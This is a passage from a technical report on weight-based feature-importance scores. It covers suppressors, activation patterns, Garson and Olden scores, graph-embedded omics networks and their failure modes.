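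A weight can even be zero because the feature was rarely recorded. Lin, Lu and colleagues proved in *On the Weight Density of L2-Regularized Linear Classification and Regression* that an SVM with an L2 penalty can have weights of exactly zero when most feature values are zero, as they are for rare microbes. An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of its support vectors, the training samples on or inside the margin, so a microbe absent from all of them gets a weight of zero. Lin and colleagues also observed that some training algorithms return small non-zero numbers instead. Whether such a microbe counts as selected can therefore depend on the software.

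### Extracting a signal and describing where it appears

Brain researchers ran into the suppressor problem early because their classifiers combine many sensors that pick up the same background activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained it with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first, with weights of 1 and −1, recovers the brain signal exactly. The two channels get equal absolute-weight scores, although the second contains no brain signal. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

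In another of their examples, an LDA classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the uninformative channel 0.04, and the classifier's output 0.92. The uninformative channel's weight is larger partly because that channel varies much less. When each weight is multiplied by its channel's within-class standard deviation, the uninformative channel's weight is about three quarters of the informative one's, still far from zero.

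The explanation Haufe and colleagues give is that there are two kinds of linear model, which run in opposite directions. A backward model calculates the signal from the data, as every classifier in this report does:

$$s=w^\top x.$$

A forward model describes how the signal appears in the data:

$$x=a\,s+\varepsilon.$$

The vector $a$ is the activation pattern. Its entry for feature $j$ is the average change in that feature per unit of the signal, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the data that is uncorrelated with the signal. A weight must both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and we can't tell from its value how much of it does each. An entry of the activation pattern describes only how the feature varies with the signal.

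Each backward model has exactly one matching forward model, and it takes two lines to find. Measure all variables from their means, multiply the forward model by $s$ and average over samples. The noise term vanishes because it is uncorrelated with $s$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)=a\,\mathrm{Var}(s).$$

Since $s=w^\top x$, the left side equals $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the features over all samples. Therefore

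$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, $\Sigma_x$ is the identity matrix and the pattern is proportional to the weights. This is the best case described earlier, in which a ranking by absolute weight makes sense.

For LDA the pattern turns out to be something familiar. Let $\pi$ be the share of sick patients. The covariance over all patients is the covariance within the classes plus a term for the distance between the class means:

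$$\Sigma_x=\Sigma+\pi(1-\pi)\,dd^\top.$$

Multiplying by the LDA weights $w=\Sigma^{-1}d$ gives

$$\Sigma_x w=d+\pi(1-\pi)\,d\,(d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d)=\left[1+\pi(1-\pi)\,d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d\right]d.$$

The bracketed term is positive, so the activation pattern is proportional to the mean differences. For the two genes with a correlation of 0.8, the weights (2.78, −2.22) give a pattern proportional to (1, 0), and the weights (1.67, −0.83) give one proportional to (1, 0.5).

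The weight is the change in the classifier's score when one gene changes and the others stay fixed, whereas the mean difference is proportional to how much the gene changes along with the score when everything varies as it does in real patients. An analyst who wants the pattern of an ordinary LDA classifier therefore doesn't need the classifier. Haufe and colleagues note that LDA improves the prediction, but its pattern contains nothing that a feature-by-feature comparison of the classes would miss.

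The equality fails for penalised classifiers, which are the norm when there are thousands of genes. If we add an L2 penalty to the pure suppressor example, with equal class sizes, by increasing each gene's variance in $\Sigma$ by 1 before inverting it, the weights become 0.60 and −0.24, and $\Sigma_x w$ becomes (0.55, 0.24). Gene 2 now has a positive entry, although its mean is the same in both classes, because the penalty leaves some of the shared noise in the output and gene 2 varies with that noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise looking at a pattern only alongside its signal, and checking the classifier's accuracy on new data before interpreting the pattern.

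### How often false features rank high

Haufe and colleagues tested patterns on a larger problem by simulating 100 datasets with 64 channels on an eight-by-eight grid. A signal related to the class appeared in two corners. A stronger distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in one of those corners and in a third corner. They measured how well different vectors matched the signal's true pattern.

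| Vector | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Activation patterns of the three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three classifiers put large weights on the corner that contained only the distractor. These weights were so stable over the 100 datasets that they would have passed a significance test, so a small p-value for a weight doesn't rule out a suppressor. An L1 penalty doesn't rule one out either, because a model with few non-zero weights may still use one of them to cancel noise. The plain correlations scored low for a different reason. A correlation, unlike a covariance, falls when noise increases, so the signal was obscured where the distractor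 was strong. Standardising the features turns every covariance into a correlation, so the same effect occurs in analyses of standardised gene expression data.

In this simulation the distractor made up 60% of the data and the signal 10%. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that such examples are specific cases with weak signals. They took real recordings from electrodes inside the brain of one resting epilepsy patient, which supplied realistic correlated noise, and divided them into trials of two invented conditions, A and B. They then added an artificial signal to the A trials, varying the number of electrodes that carried it from 2 to all 38 usable ones, and its strength from 1 to 8 times the variation in the average B trial.

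Their score for an electrode was the average absolute weight over its 1,001 time points, so the experiment directly tests the absolute-weight score. They trained a linear SVM and a sparse method that learns one weight per electrode (multiple kernel learning). Both methods gave false positives when the signal was weak, but none when it was strong. An electrode without a signal rarely made the top ten. Averaging over time points also helped. For the SVM, it raised the cosine similarity between the weights and the true signal (1 means a perfect match in direction) from 0.66 for single time points to 0.84 for whole electrodes. Separate tests of each electrode gave false positives when the signal was strong.

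This is good evidence that the worst cases are unusual, at least for strong signals, but it is weaker evidence about top-ten lists. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report that in real recordings of this type, only 2% to 20% of electrodes typically respond to a given condition, which would be at most eight of 38. An SVM normally gives every electrode some weight, so a top ten would then include at least two electrodes that do not respond. False positives were rarest when many electrodes carried the signal, so few electrodes without it were left to choose.

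A strong signal probably helped partly because an SVM's loss is zero for every sample beyond the margin. If the signal alone puts all the samples there, cancelling noise reduces the loss no further. In the LDA formula, by contrast, doubling all the mean differences doubles all the weights, so the suppressor keeps its rank. If this explanation is right, the result should carry over best to easy problems such as telling tumours from healthy tissue. Predicting which patients will respond to a drug is usually much harder. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concede that it isn't straightforward to know which case a real dataset belongs to, and that they did not vary the correlations between electrodes, which affect the suppressor's weight.

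### Is a suppressor a false positive?

Suppose a classifier predicts a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure has a baseline that rises with age, so the classifier corrects for age, and age gets a large weight. Haufe and colleagues, who use this example in their 2026 paper, regard a high importance score for age as a failure of the scoring method. They hold scores to a standard called the statistical association property: a method has it if a feature can be important only when that feature, taken alone, is associated with the class. Absolute weights don't have this property. In a two-feature model like the one above, with noise standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the other weight is

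$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

which has no upper limit as $s_2$ shrinks.

The weight on age can be defended as a correct description of the model that is wrong only when someone reads it as a description of the disease. Changing the age in the patient's record while leaving the blood pressure as it is changes the output. Retraining without age makes the predictions worse, just as accuracy fell from 80% to 69% without gene 2. A hospital would therefore be making a mistake if it dropped age from its form because age has no association with the disease.

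Haufe and colleagues reply that even the phrase "the model uses this feature" is less clear than it sounds. In their simplest example, one feature equals the class minus some independent noise, and a second feature is the noise itself. The best model adds the two, so its output is exactly the class. The noise feature has a weight of 1, the same as the other feature, but the output is statistically independent of it. If the noise changed in the real world, both features would change and the output would not. The output would change if someone edited one feature's column in the table and left the other alone.

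This matters in practice when the feature is sensitive. A hiring model with a large weight on sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another measurement, such as a test score on which men and women differ for reasons unrelated to the job. Deleting the feature and measuring the change in accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because accuracy drops in both.

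The argument about the hiring model is convincing, but the association property is too strict as a general test of importance. In the exclusive-or example, a method with the property would have to score both features as unimportant, although together they determine the class. Haufe and colleagues list unknown interactions between genes among the discoveries that people hope to make with importance scores, but their property would rule out interactions like this one. The property is also too lenient for some data. Where most genes differ between the classes, as in the breast cancer data of Bontonou and colleagues, nearly any list of genes will pass. Pure suppressors must be rare in such data. The more common problem is a gene like the one with weight −0.83, which differs between the classes but in the opposite direction to its weight. Such a gene satisfies the property, but labelling it "up"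 in a table would still misdescribe its role in the classifier.

A suppressor's score is therefore an error under only some of the four meanings of importance. It correctly describes the fitted function and identifies a measurement worth keeping, but it is a false positive for a biologist looking for genes that change in the disease. Activation patterns suit the biologist's question better, and methods such as PatternLocal extend them to nonlinear models.

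An analyst can often recognise a suppressor by retraining the classifier without the features most correlated with it. In the two-gene example, gene 2's weight changes from −2.22 to zero when gene 1 is removed, while gene 1 still has a weight of 1 when gene 2 is removed. With thousands of genes, a suppressor may cancel noise spread over hundreds of other genes, and removing a few of them may change very little.

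## Weight scores for neural networks: first-layer averages, Garson and Olden

In a neural network, a gene's influence depends on its weights to all the hidden units and on the weights that lead from those units to the output. Three common methods reduce these weights to one number per gene, and they can rank the same genes differently.

### Three scores for one network

The example network has two standardised genes as inputs, three ReLU hidden units and one output. As before, $v_{uj}$ is the weight from gene $j$ to hidden unit $u$, and $r_u$ is the weight from that unit to the output. All the constants are zero.

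| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from gene 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight from gene 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Output weight | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The first-layer score is the average absolute weight between a gene and the $H$ hidden units:

$$F_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{u=1}^{H}|v_{uj}|.$$

Gene 1 scores (4 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 1.67 and gene 2 scores (1 + 1.5 + 1.5)/3 = 1.33, so gene 1 ranks first. Most of gene 1's score comes from unit 1, whose output weight is only 0.1. If that output weight were zero, unit 1 would have no effect on any prediction, but gene 1's score would still be 1.67.

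Garson's algorithm, from a 1991 article called *Interpreting neural network connection weights*, follows each connection through to the output. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* gives it as a formula, which amounts to four steps:

1. Multiply each first-layer weight by the output weight of its hidden unit and take the absolute value, $|v_{uj}r_u|$.
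2. Within each hidden unit, divide each gene's product by the sum of the products of all genes. The result is the gene's share of that unit.
3. Add up each gene's shares over all hidden units.
4. Divide by the total for all genes, so that the scores add up to 1.

| | Share of unit 1 | Share of unit 2 | Share of unit 3 | Sum | Garson's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 0.4/0.5 = 0.80 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.43 |
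| Gene 2 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.20 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 1.70 | 0.57 |

Gene 2 now ranks first. The output weights appear to have contributed to this result, but they cancel in the second step:

$$\frac{|v_{uj}r_u|}{\sum_k|v_{uk}r_u|}=\frac{|r_u|\,|v_{uj}|}{|r_u|\sum_k|v_{uk}|}=\frac{|v_{uj}|}{\sum_k|v_{uk}|}.$$

The dye study simplifies its formula in the same way, and *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* gives only the version without output weights. In this form, Garson's score uses only first-layer weights, and every hidden unit contributes a total of 1, however little it affects the output. In a network with several outputs, the score would rank the inputs the same way for every output.

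The output weights cancel because step 2 divides by products that contain them. Dividing by the first-layer weights alone would preserve the output weights and give scores of 0.28 and 0.72 in the example. An analyst who reports "Garson importance" should therefore state the formula used.

Olden and Jackson proposed a different score in 2002, the connection-weight product. It multiplies the weights along each path from a gene to the output and adds up the results with their signs:

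$$O_j=\sum_{u=1}^{H}r_u v_{uj}.$$

Gene 1 scores 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.4. Gene 2 scores 0.1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.1, because its paths through units 2 and 3 cancel. To see what the signs add, change the output weight of unit 3 from 1 to −1. With gene 1 at zero, gene 2 originally raised the output whether it went up or down. After the change, the output rises and falls with gene 2. Only Olden's product registers the difference:

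| Score | Original: gene 1 | Original: gene 2 | Changed: gene 1 | Changed: gene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer score | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Garson's score | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Olden's product | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.1 |

The cancellation in the original network would be correct if the hidden units were linear, meaning that they passed on their weighted sums unchanged. The whole network would then be a linear score,

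$$s=\sum_u r_u\sum_j v_{uj}x_j=\sum_j O_jx_j,$$

and Olden's product would be the gene's weight in it. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, a guide for users of a popular linear classifier, accordingly treats the product as the counterpart of that classifier's coefficients.

With ReLU units, paths cancel only when their units are above zero for the same patient. Units 2 and 3 are both above zero only if gene 1 is more than three times the absolute value of gene 2. If the genes are independent and normally distributed, this holds for about 10% of patients. For about 80%, exactly one of the two units is above zero, and gene 2 has a strong effect in one direction or the other. Gene 2's score of 0.1 describes few of these patients well. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) nevertheless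 recommends the product over Garson's score, based on simulated data.

### Deeper networks

Garson's algorithm was designed for a single hidden layer. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, a manual page for an R package, restricts it to networks with one hidden layer and one output. Olden's product extends easily to more layers. If $V$ is the matrix of first-layer weights and $r$ the row of output weights, the products for all genes are $rV$. Each further hidden layer adds one matrix:

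$$O=r\,W_L\cdots W_2V.$$

Suppose the hidden layers have 64 and 16 units. Then $V$ has 64 rows and one column per gene, $W_2$ has 16 rows and 64 columns, and $r$ has 16 entries. Multiplying them gives one number per gene, the sum over all 64 × 16 = 1,024 paths from that gene to the output. Many omics networks have two softmax outputs instead of a single output. For these, $r$ should be the difference between the two rows of output weights, because only the difference affects the probabilities.

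Some networks also have skip connections, which link the inputs directly to the output. *Variable importance using connection weights*, from the NeuralNetTools manual, explains that the package adds the weights of these connections to Olden's product but removes them before computing Garson's score. A gene that acts mainly through a skip connection can therefore look unimportant by Garson's score. The manual also warns against comparing products between models. Doubling all the output weights of a network, for instance, doubles every product without changing the order in which the network ranks patients.

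### A first-layer average as evidence

In *GRC-ProbNet*, Shah, Todd and colleagues (2026) used first-layer weights to argue that a classifier relied on a new kind of input, the uncertainty in outlines of the heart's structures. The classifier, a neural network, was meant to tell diseased hearts from healthy ones in CT scans. Software first outlined seven structures of the heart, and the network then received 770 measurements of their appearance and shape. To these they added seven uncertainty inputs, one per structure.

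The average first-layer weight magnitude was 0.0929 for the uncertainty inputs and 0.0683 for all inputs. The paper concluded from this that the network had learned to use the uncertainty inputs and that they carried a real signal.

The comparison is weak evidence for either claim. Training starts from random weights, so even a useless input usually ends up with non-zero weights. Seven columns of random numbers would have been a better baseline than the average of all inputs. That average may also be low even if the inputs are useful, because each structure has 107 appearance and shape measurements, many of them probably correlated, and training can split a weight among correlated features.

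Shah and colleagues tested the extra inputs more directly by measuring whether they improved the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased scan above a random healthy one. The AUROC rose from 91.25% to 92.71% with one measure of uncertainty per structure and to 92.92% with another, but fell to 89.38% with a third. With only 40 scans and standard deviations of 8 to 11 percentage points across training runs, none of these differences is convincing.

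### Scores for networks built on gene graphs

Several omics classifiers use a more complicated form of absolute-weight score because their first layer follows a graph of related genes. *A graph-embedded deep feedforward network for disease outcome classification and feature selection* (Kong and Yu, 2018) introduced this design. The first hidden layer has one unit per gene, and each unit receives input only from that gene and its neighbours in the graph. The paper's breast cancer data had 9,211 genes and 707 patients. A fully connected first layer with one unit per gene would have about 85 million weights, and the graph removes most of them.

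We can label each hidden unit by its gene, so that $v_{kj}$ is the weight from gene $j$ to the unit of gene $k$. Let $q_{mj}$ be the weight from gene $j$'s unit to unit $m$ in the second hidden layer. The published scores combine three sums, taken only over connections that exist:

$$\text{out}_j=\sum_k|v_{kj}|,\qquad \text{in}_j=\sum_k|v_{jk}|,\qquad \text{next}_j=\sum_m|q_{mj}|.$$

The first sum contains the weights that multiply gene $j$'s own value. The second contains the weights that lead into gene $j$'s unit, nearly all of which multiply the values of its neighbours.

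*Network-Based Machine Learning Methods for Omics Data* (Kong, 2020) describes a score called Graph Connection Weights, which reduces the first sum for genes with more than 50 connections. *forgeNet* (Kong and Yu, 2019) adapted the score to graphs built from decision trees, where an edge joins two genes if a tree splits on one immediately after the other. MOTGNN (Yang and Chen) also uses such graphs, and engGNN combines one with a graph of known interactions.

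| Score | Formula | Input scaling | Correction for many neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Connection Weights (Kong) | $\min(50/d_j,\,1)\cdot\text{out}_j+\text{next}_j$ | standardised | above 50 connections |
| forgeNet (Kong and Yu) | $\text{out}_j+\text{in}_j+\text{next}_j$ | standardised | none |
| MOTGNN (Yang and Chen) | $\text{out}_j$ | min-max, 0 to 1 | none |
| *engGNN* | $\text{out}_j+\text{in}_j$, added over two graphs | standardised | none |

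Here $d_j$ is the number of connections of gene $j$, including the one to its own unit.

All four descriptions trace the score to Olden and Jackson's connection weights, but none of the formulas keeps the signs or multiplies weights along a path. Two of the formulas add the next-layer weights instead of multiplying by them. If every weight leading out of a gene's unit were zero, the unit would have no effect on the output, but its incoming weights would still raise the gene's score. Olden's product would work unchanged for these networks, since a missing connection is a zero in the first matrix.

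The second sum causes a further problem in forgeNet and engGNN. Suppose training leaves gene $j$ with zero weights to every unit, including its own. The network's output then doesn't depend on gene $j$. The gene's score can still be high, because its neighbours may have large weights into its unit, and the score then reflects their influence. This might be useful to a biologist looking for an active region of the graph, but it's misleading in a ranking of single genes.

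MOTGNN avoids this problem by using only the first sum, but its min-max scaling can distort the ranking, as in the earlier example of the two microbes. MOTGNN also trains separate first layers for DNA methylation, gene expression and microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), then combines their outputs in a final network. Yang and Chen measure the importance of a whole data type by adding up the absolute weights from its part of the network into the final one. In the colorectal cancer data, gene expression accounted for about 42% of the total. The scores of individual genes don't include these later weights, so two genes can have equal scores even if the final network relies much more on one gene's data type than on the other's.

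The description of *engGNN* says that its scores "lack direct intrinsic meaning" but that their order identifies the most influential features. The claim about order needs its own justification. Scores with no natural unit can be used to rank features if they increase with influence, but a sum of first-layer weights can also increase for other reasons.

Researchers also use the formulas to select inputs. Yang, Bao and Hong (2022), in *Alzheimer-Compound Identification Based on Data Fusion and forgeNet_SVM*, used the forgeNet score to cut 2,423 chemical features to 900 before training an SVM to recognise compounds related to Alzheimer's disease. They tried ten list lengths and chose 900 because it gave some of the best results. The score doesn't need to be as accurate for this as for naming disease genes, because the SVM can perform well even if many of the 900 features are in the wrong order.

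### Why well-connected genes rank high

A sum of absolute values grows with the number of terms. If a gene's weights are pure noise with standard deviation $s$, each has an expected absolute value of about $0.8s$, as shown earlier for repeated models. A gene with $d$ such weights therefore has an expected sum of

$$0.8\,s\,d.$$

This doesn't matter in a fully connected layer, because every gene has the same number of weights, but in a graph-embedded layer one gene may have three connections and another 300.

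For example, a gene with 100 connections and an average absolute weight of 0.1 has a first sum of 10, while a gene with five connections and an average of 0.3 has a first sum of 1.5. The first gene ranks higher in MOTGNN's formula, even if its weights are noise and the second gene's are not. In a database of known interactions, a gene may have many connections partly because researchers have studied it more, so the score can favour well-studied genes.

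The preprint of Kong and Yu's 2018 paper scored genes without using the network's weights. Kong and Yu changed each gene's value by a small percentage in the test samples, ran the network again, and divided the average change in the predicted probability by the change in the gene. The result approximates a gradient. A gene with many neighbours gets a high score only if the network's output responds strongly to it, so this method didn't need the correction that their other method, which sums over connections, required.

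Graph Connection Weights does include such a sum, and Kong explains that the limit of 50 prevents genes with many connections from being "overly influential". The limit corrects only part of the bias. Below 50 connections, the sum still grows in proportion to their number, and above 50 it equals 50 times the average absolute weight. In the example, the gene with 100 connections falls from 10 to 5, still well above 1.5. The next-layer sum has the same number of weights for every gene, which dilutes the difference somewhat.

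The right limit also depends on the graph. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Embedding Deep Learning Guides Microbial Biomarkers' Identification*, applied the same formula, again with a limit of 50, to gut microbes in inflammatory bowel disease. Their graph had 736 microbes and 18,034 edges, or about 49 neighbours per microbe. The limit therefore corrected only the microbes with more neighbours than average, so a microbe with 40 neighbours kept its full advantage over one with 4.

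The later formulas have no limit, though the bias is easier to defend when the graph comes from decision trees. A gene has many edges in such a graph because the trees often chose it to separate the classes, so its number of edges already contains information about its usefulness. But if this information from the trees dominates the score, the analyst learns little from the ranking about the neural network they meant to explain. The graphs in MOTGNN are sparse, with 2.1 to 2.8 edges per feature, so many scores there depend on only a few weights.

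In some of Kong's simulations, well-connected genes and their neighbours determined the class, so a score biased towards well-connected genes would have looked accurate. Kong also simulated data in which the relevant genes were scattered over the graph, which is a fairer test of the ranking.

Dividing each sum by the number of connections would remove the growth but introduce a different error. An average of three weights varies more by chance than an average of 300, so genes with few connections would be overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the list. A better correction would compare each gene's score with its own baseline, found by shuffling the class labels and retraining the network on the same graph, perhaps a hundred times. A gene would rank high only if its real score clearly exceeded its scores from the shuffled runs, which would be higher for genes with many connections.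 This takes little time for small networks. Yang and Chen report an average of 1.75 minutes per run on the colorectal cancer data, so a hundred runs would take about three hours.

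## Why weight scores fail in nonlinear networks

First-layer scores, Garson's scores and Olden's products each give a gene the same value for every patient. But in a ReLU network, a gene's effect on the output can differ between patients, because different hidden units are active for different patients.

### The gradient of a ReLU network

As explained earlier, the gradient for gene $j$ adds up its paths through only those hidden units that are on, meaning above zero, for a given patient:

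$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}=\sum_{u\ \text{on for}\ x} r_u v_{uj},\qquad\text{or in matrix form}\qquad \nabla s(x)=r\,D(x)\,V.$$

As before, $V$ contains the first-layer weights and $r$ the output weights. $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on for patient $x$ and a 0 for each unit that is off. The gradient for patient $x$ is $rD(x)V$, so Olden's product, $rV$, is the gradient for a patient whose inputs turn on every hidden unit, and there may be no such patient.

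The three-unit network used earlier to compare the scores had Olden products of 1.4 for gene 1 and 0.1 for gene 2. These are its gradients for four patients:

| Gene 1, gene 2 | Units that are on | Gradient for gene 1 | Gradient for gene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0, −1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| −2, 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

No single number describes gene 2's effect in all four patients.

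With more hidden layers, the gradient has one diagonal matrix per layer, placed between the weight matrices. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes software that calculates this gradient for each sample. The paper criticises Garson's and Olden's methods for using only the weights, whereas the gradient also depends on the activation functions and the input values.

Averaging gradients over patients gives one number per gene again, but *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) warns that a feature with a strong effect in only a few samples gets a low average. For example, a gene with a gradient of 5 in two patients out of 100 and 0 in the rest has a mean squared gradient of 0.5. A gene with a gradient of 0.8 in every patient scores 0.64 and ranks higher, although the first gene might identify a rare form of the disease.

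### Four networks that defeat the scores

Rescaling a hidden unit is the simplest way to make first-layer scores misleading. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its output weight by 10 cancels the change. In the three-unit network, this changes unit 2's incoming weights from 0.5 and 1.5 to 5 and 15, and its output weight from 1 to 0.1. Every patient's prediction stays the same, but the first-layer score of gene 1 rises from 1.67 to 3.17 and that of gene 2 from 1.33 to 5.83, which reverses their order. Garson's scores and Olden's products don't change, because the genes' shares of each unit and the products along each path stay the same.

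An analyst could use this trick to choose which gene ranks first. If a gene has the largest absolute weight in any hidden unit, scaling up that unit far enough puts the gene at the top. A network with 64 hidden units could have up to 64 different top genes without any change in its predictions.

Two hidden units can also cancel each other. Suppose unit 1 receives only gene 1, with a weight of 1, and has an output weight of 1. Units 2 and 3 receive only gene 2, each with a weight of 5, and have output weights of 1 and −1. Units 2 and 3 always have the same value, so their contributions cancel and gene 2 has no effect on any prediction. Yet gene 2 has a first-layer score of 3.33 and a Garson score of 0.67, while gene 1 scores 0.33 on both. Olden's products are correct, with 1 for gene 1 and 0 for gene 2. Exact copies are unlikely in a trained network, but similar units that partly cancel also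 inflate the first-layer and Garson scores.

Olden's product fails when a gene matters in both directions. Two hidden units with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 produce

$$\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,-x_1)=|x_1|.$$

A classifier might learn this function for a hormone that is harmful at both high and low levels. The output depends only on gene 1, yet Olden's product for gene 1 is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a gene the network ignores. The other two scores correctly rank gene 1 first.

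The reason is that $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$ for every number $z$. In a network with one hidden layer and no constants in its hidden units, it follows that

$$s(x)-s(-x)=\sum_u r_u\sum_j v_{uj}x_j=\sum_j O_jx_j.$$

Olden's products thus describe only how the network's output differs between a patient and a hypothetical counterpart, with every gene the same distance from average as the patient's but in the opposite direction. They miss any effect that is the same in both.

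All three scores fail in the last example. Suppose one hidden unit outputs $\max(0,x_1)$ and another outputs $\max(0,5x_2-50)$, both with output weights of 1. The second unit switches on only when gene 2 is more than 10 standard deviations above its mean. In a standardised dataset of 40 patients, no value can be more than $\sqrt{39}\approx6.2$ standard deviations from the mean, so the unit is off for all of them. Gene 2 still has a first-layer score of 2.5, against 0.5 for gene 1, and an Olden product of 5, against 1. Garson's method gives both genes a score of 0.5. Training can't correct the unit by reducing the prediction error, because small changes to the unit's weights don't affect that error.

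| Network | First-layer score | Garson's score | Olden's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit rescaled | wrong | correct | correct |
| Two units cancel | wrong | wrong | correct |
| Output is $\lvert x_1\rvert$ | correct | correct | wrong |
| One unit never on | wrong | wrong | wrong |

A score only has to stay the same to count as correct for the rescaled network, because rescaling doesn't change the network's function. The average absolute gradient over the patients is correct in all four cases.

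### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They argue that such networks should always receive the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Their reason is that a network often has more weights than it needs to represent a function, so training from different starting points can end at different weights, and feature importance shouldn't depend on which weights it reached.

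First-layer scores violate this axiom because rescaling a unit changes them but not the function. Garson's scores also violate it, because deleting the two cancelling units raises gene 1's score from 0.33 to 1 without changing any prediction. In the original network, Garson's scores violate another axiom, often called dummy, which requires a feature with no effect on the function to score zero.

Olden's product satisfies implementation invariance in a network with one hidden layer because it depends only on how the function behaves for extremely large inputs, where the hidden units' constants no longer matter. This is unhelpful because it gives a high score to the gene whose unit is never on. With two hidden layers, the product fails the axiom. A first-layer unit's output is never negative, so a second-layer unit that receives only that output, with a weight of −1, is off for every input.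 It has no effect on the function but still contributes to the product.

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the axiom for methods that explain one prediction at a time, but their argument also applies to ranking features for the whole network. None of the four meanings of importance depends on how a network stores its function. A biologist looking for disease genes therefore has no reason to look at the individual weights, unlike an engineer who wants to compress the network.

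Gradients satisfy the axiom because they depend only on the function, but they can be zero for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be lower if $x$ were 0. Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by adding up gradients at points between a reference input and the actual one.

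Pizarroso and colleagues also expect the gradients to be the same for any network that predicts accurately enough, however it was trained. This is true of identical functions but not of nearly identical ones. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give the counterexample

$$\frac{1}{n}\cos(n^2x_1)+x_2.$$

With $n=100$, this function never differs from $x_2$ by more than 0.01, but its slope in $x_1$ reaches 100. Few classifiers are likely to be this jagged, but good accuracy alone doesn't guarantee meaningful gradients.

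### The floor under useless genes

First-layer scores have another problem in omics data, which is that training starts from random weights and may barely change most of them. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, by default draws each weight of a layer with $d$ inputs uniformly between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$. For 20,000 genes, the limits are ±0.00707. The average absolute value is half the limit, so before training every gene has an expected first-layer score of

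$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{20{,}000}}\approx0.0035.$$

With 64 hidden units, the scores vary around this value with a standard deviation of about 0.00026. The top 50 genes of an untrained network would have scores from about 0.0043 to 0.0046, and their ranking would be due entirely to chance.

Training on few patients doesn't remove this floor. For a single patient $x$ with loss $\ell$, the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's incoming weights is

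$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,r_u\,x$$

if the unit is on, and zero otherwise. Each step of gradient descent can therefore only add multiples of the patients' own expression profiles to the weights. Forty standardised profiles span at most 39 of the 20,000 possible directions. In the other 19,961, which contain about 99.8% of the squared size of a random start, the weights never move.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions the frozen subspace. They show that in linear networks the starting weights in this subspace can harm predictions for new samples no matter how long training lasts, and they recommend small starting weights. The optimiser Adam can leave the span of the profiles because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight. But it doesn't tend to return useless weights to zero, so it doesn't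 remove the floor either.

The floor also hides real effects. Suppose training shifts all of a useful gene's weights by an amount $\delta$, up or down, from a random start between $-B$ and $B$. If $\delta$ is smaller than $B$, the expected score becomes

$$\frac{B}{2}+\frac{\delta^2}{2B}.$$

Shifts towards zero largely offset shifts away from it, leaving only a small quadratic term. With $B=0.00707$ and $\delta=0.002$, the score rises by 0.00028. That is about one standard deviation of the scores of useless genes, so thousands of the 20,000 genes could have a score that high by chance. If the analyst subtracts the starting weights before taking absolute values, the gene's score is 0.002, none of it from the starting weights. Useless genes then score above zero only because of changes made during training, including those caused by chance correlations among the patients. This correction only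 requires saving the starting weights.

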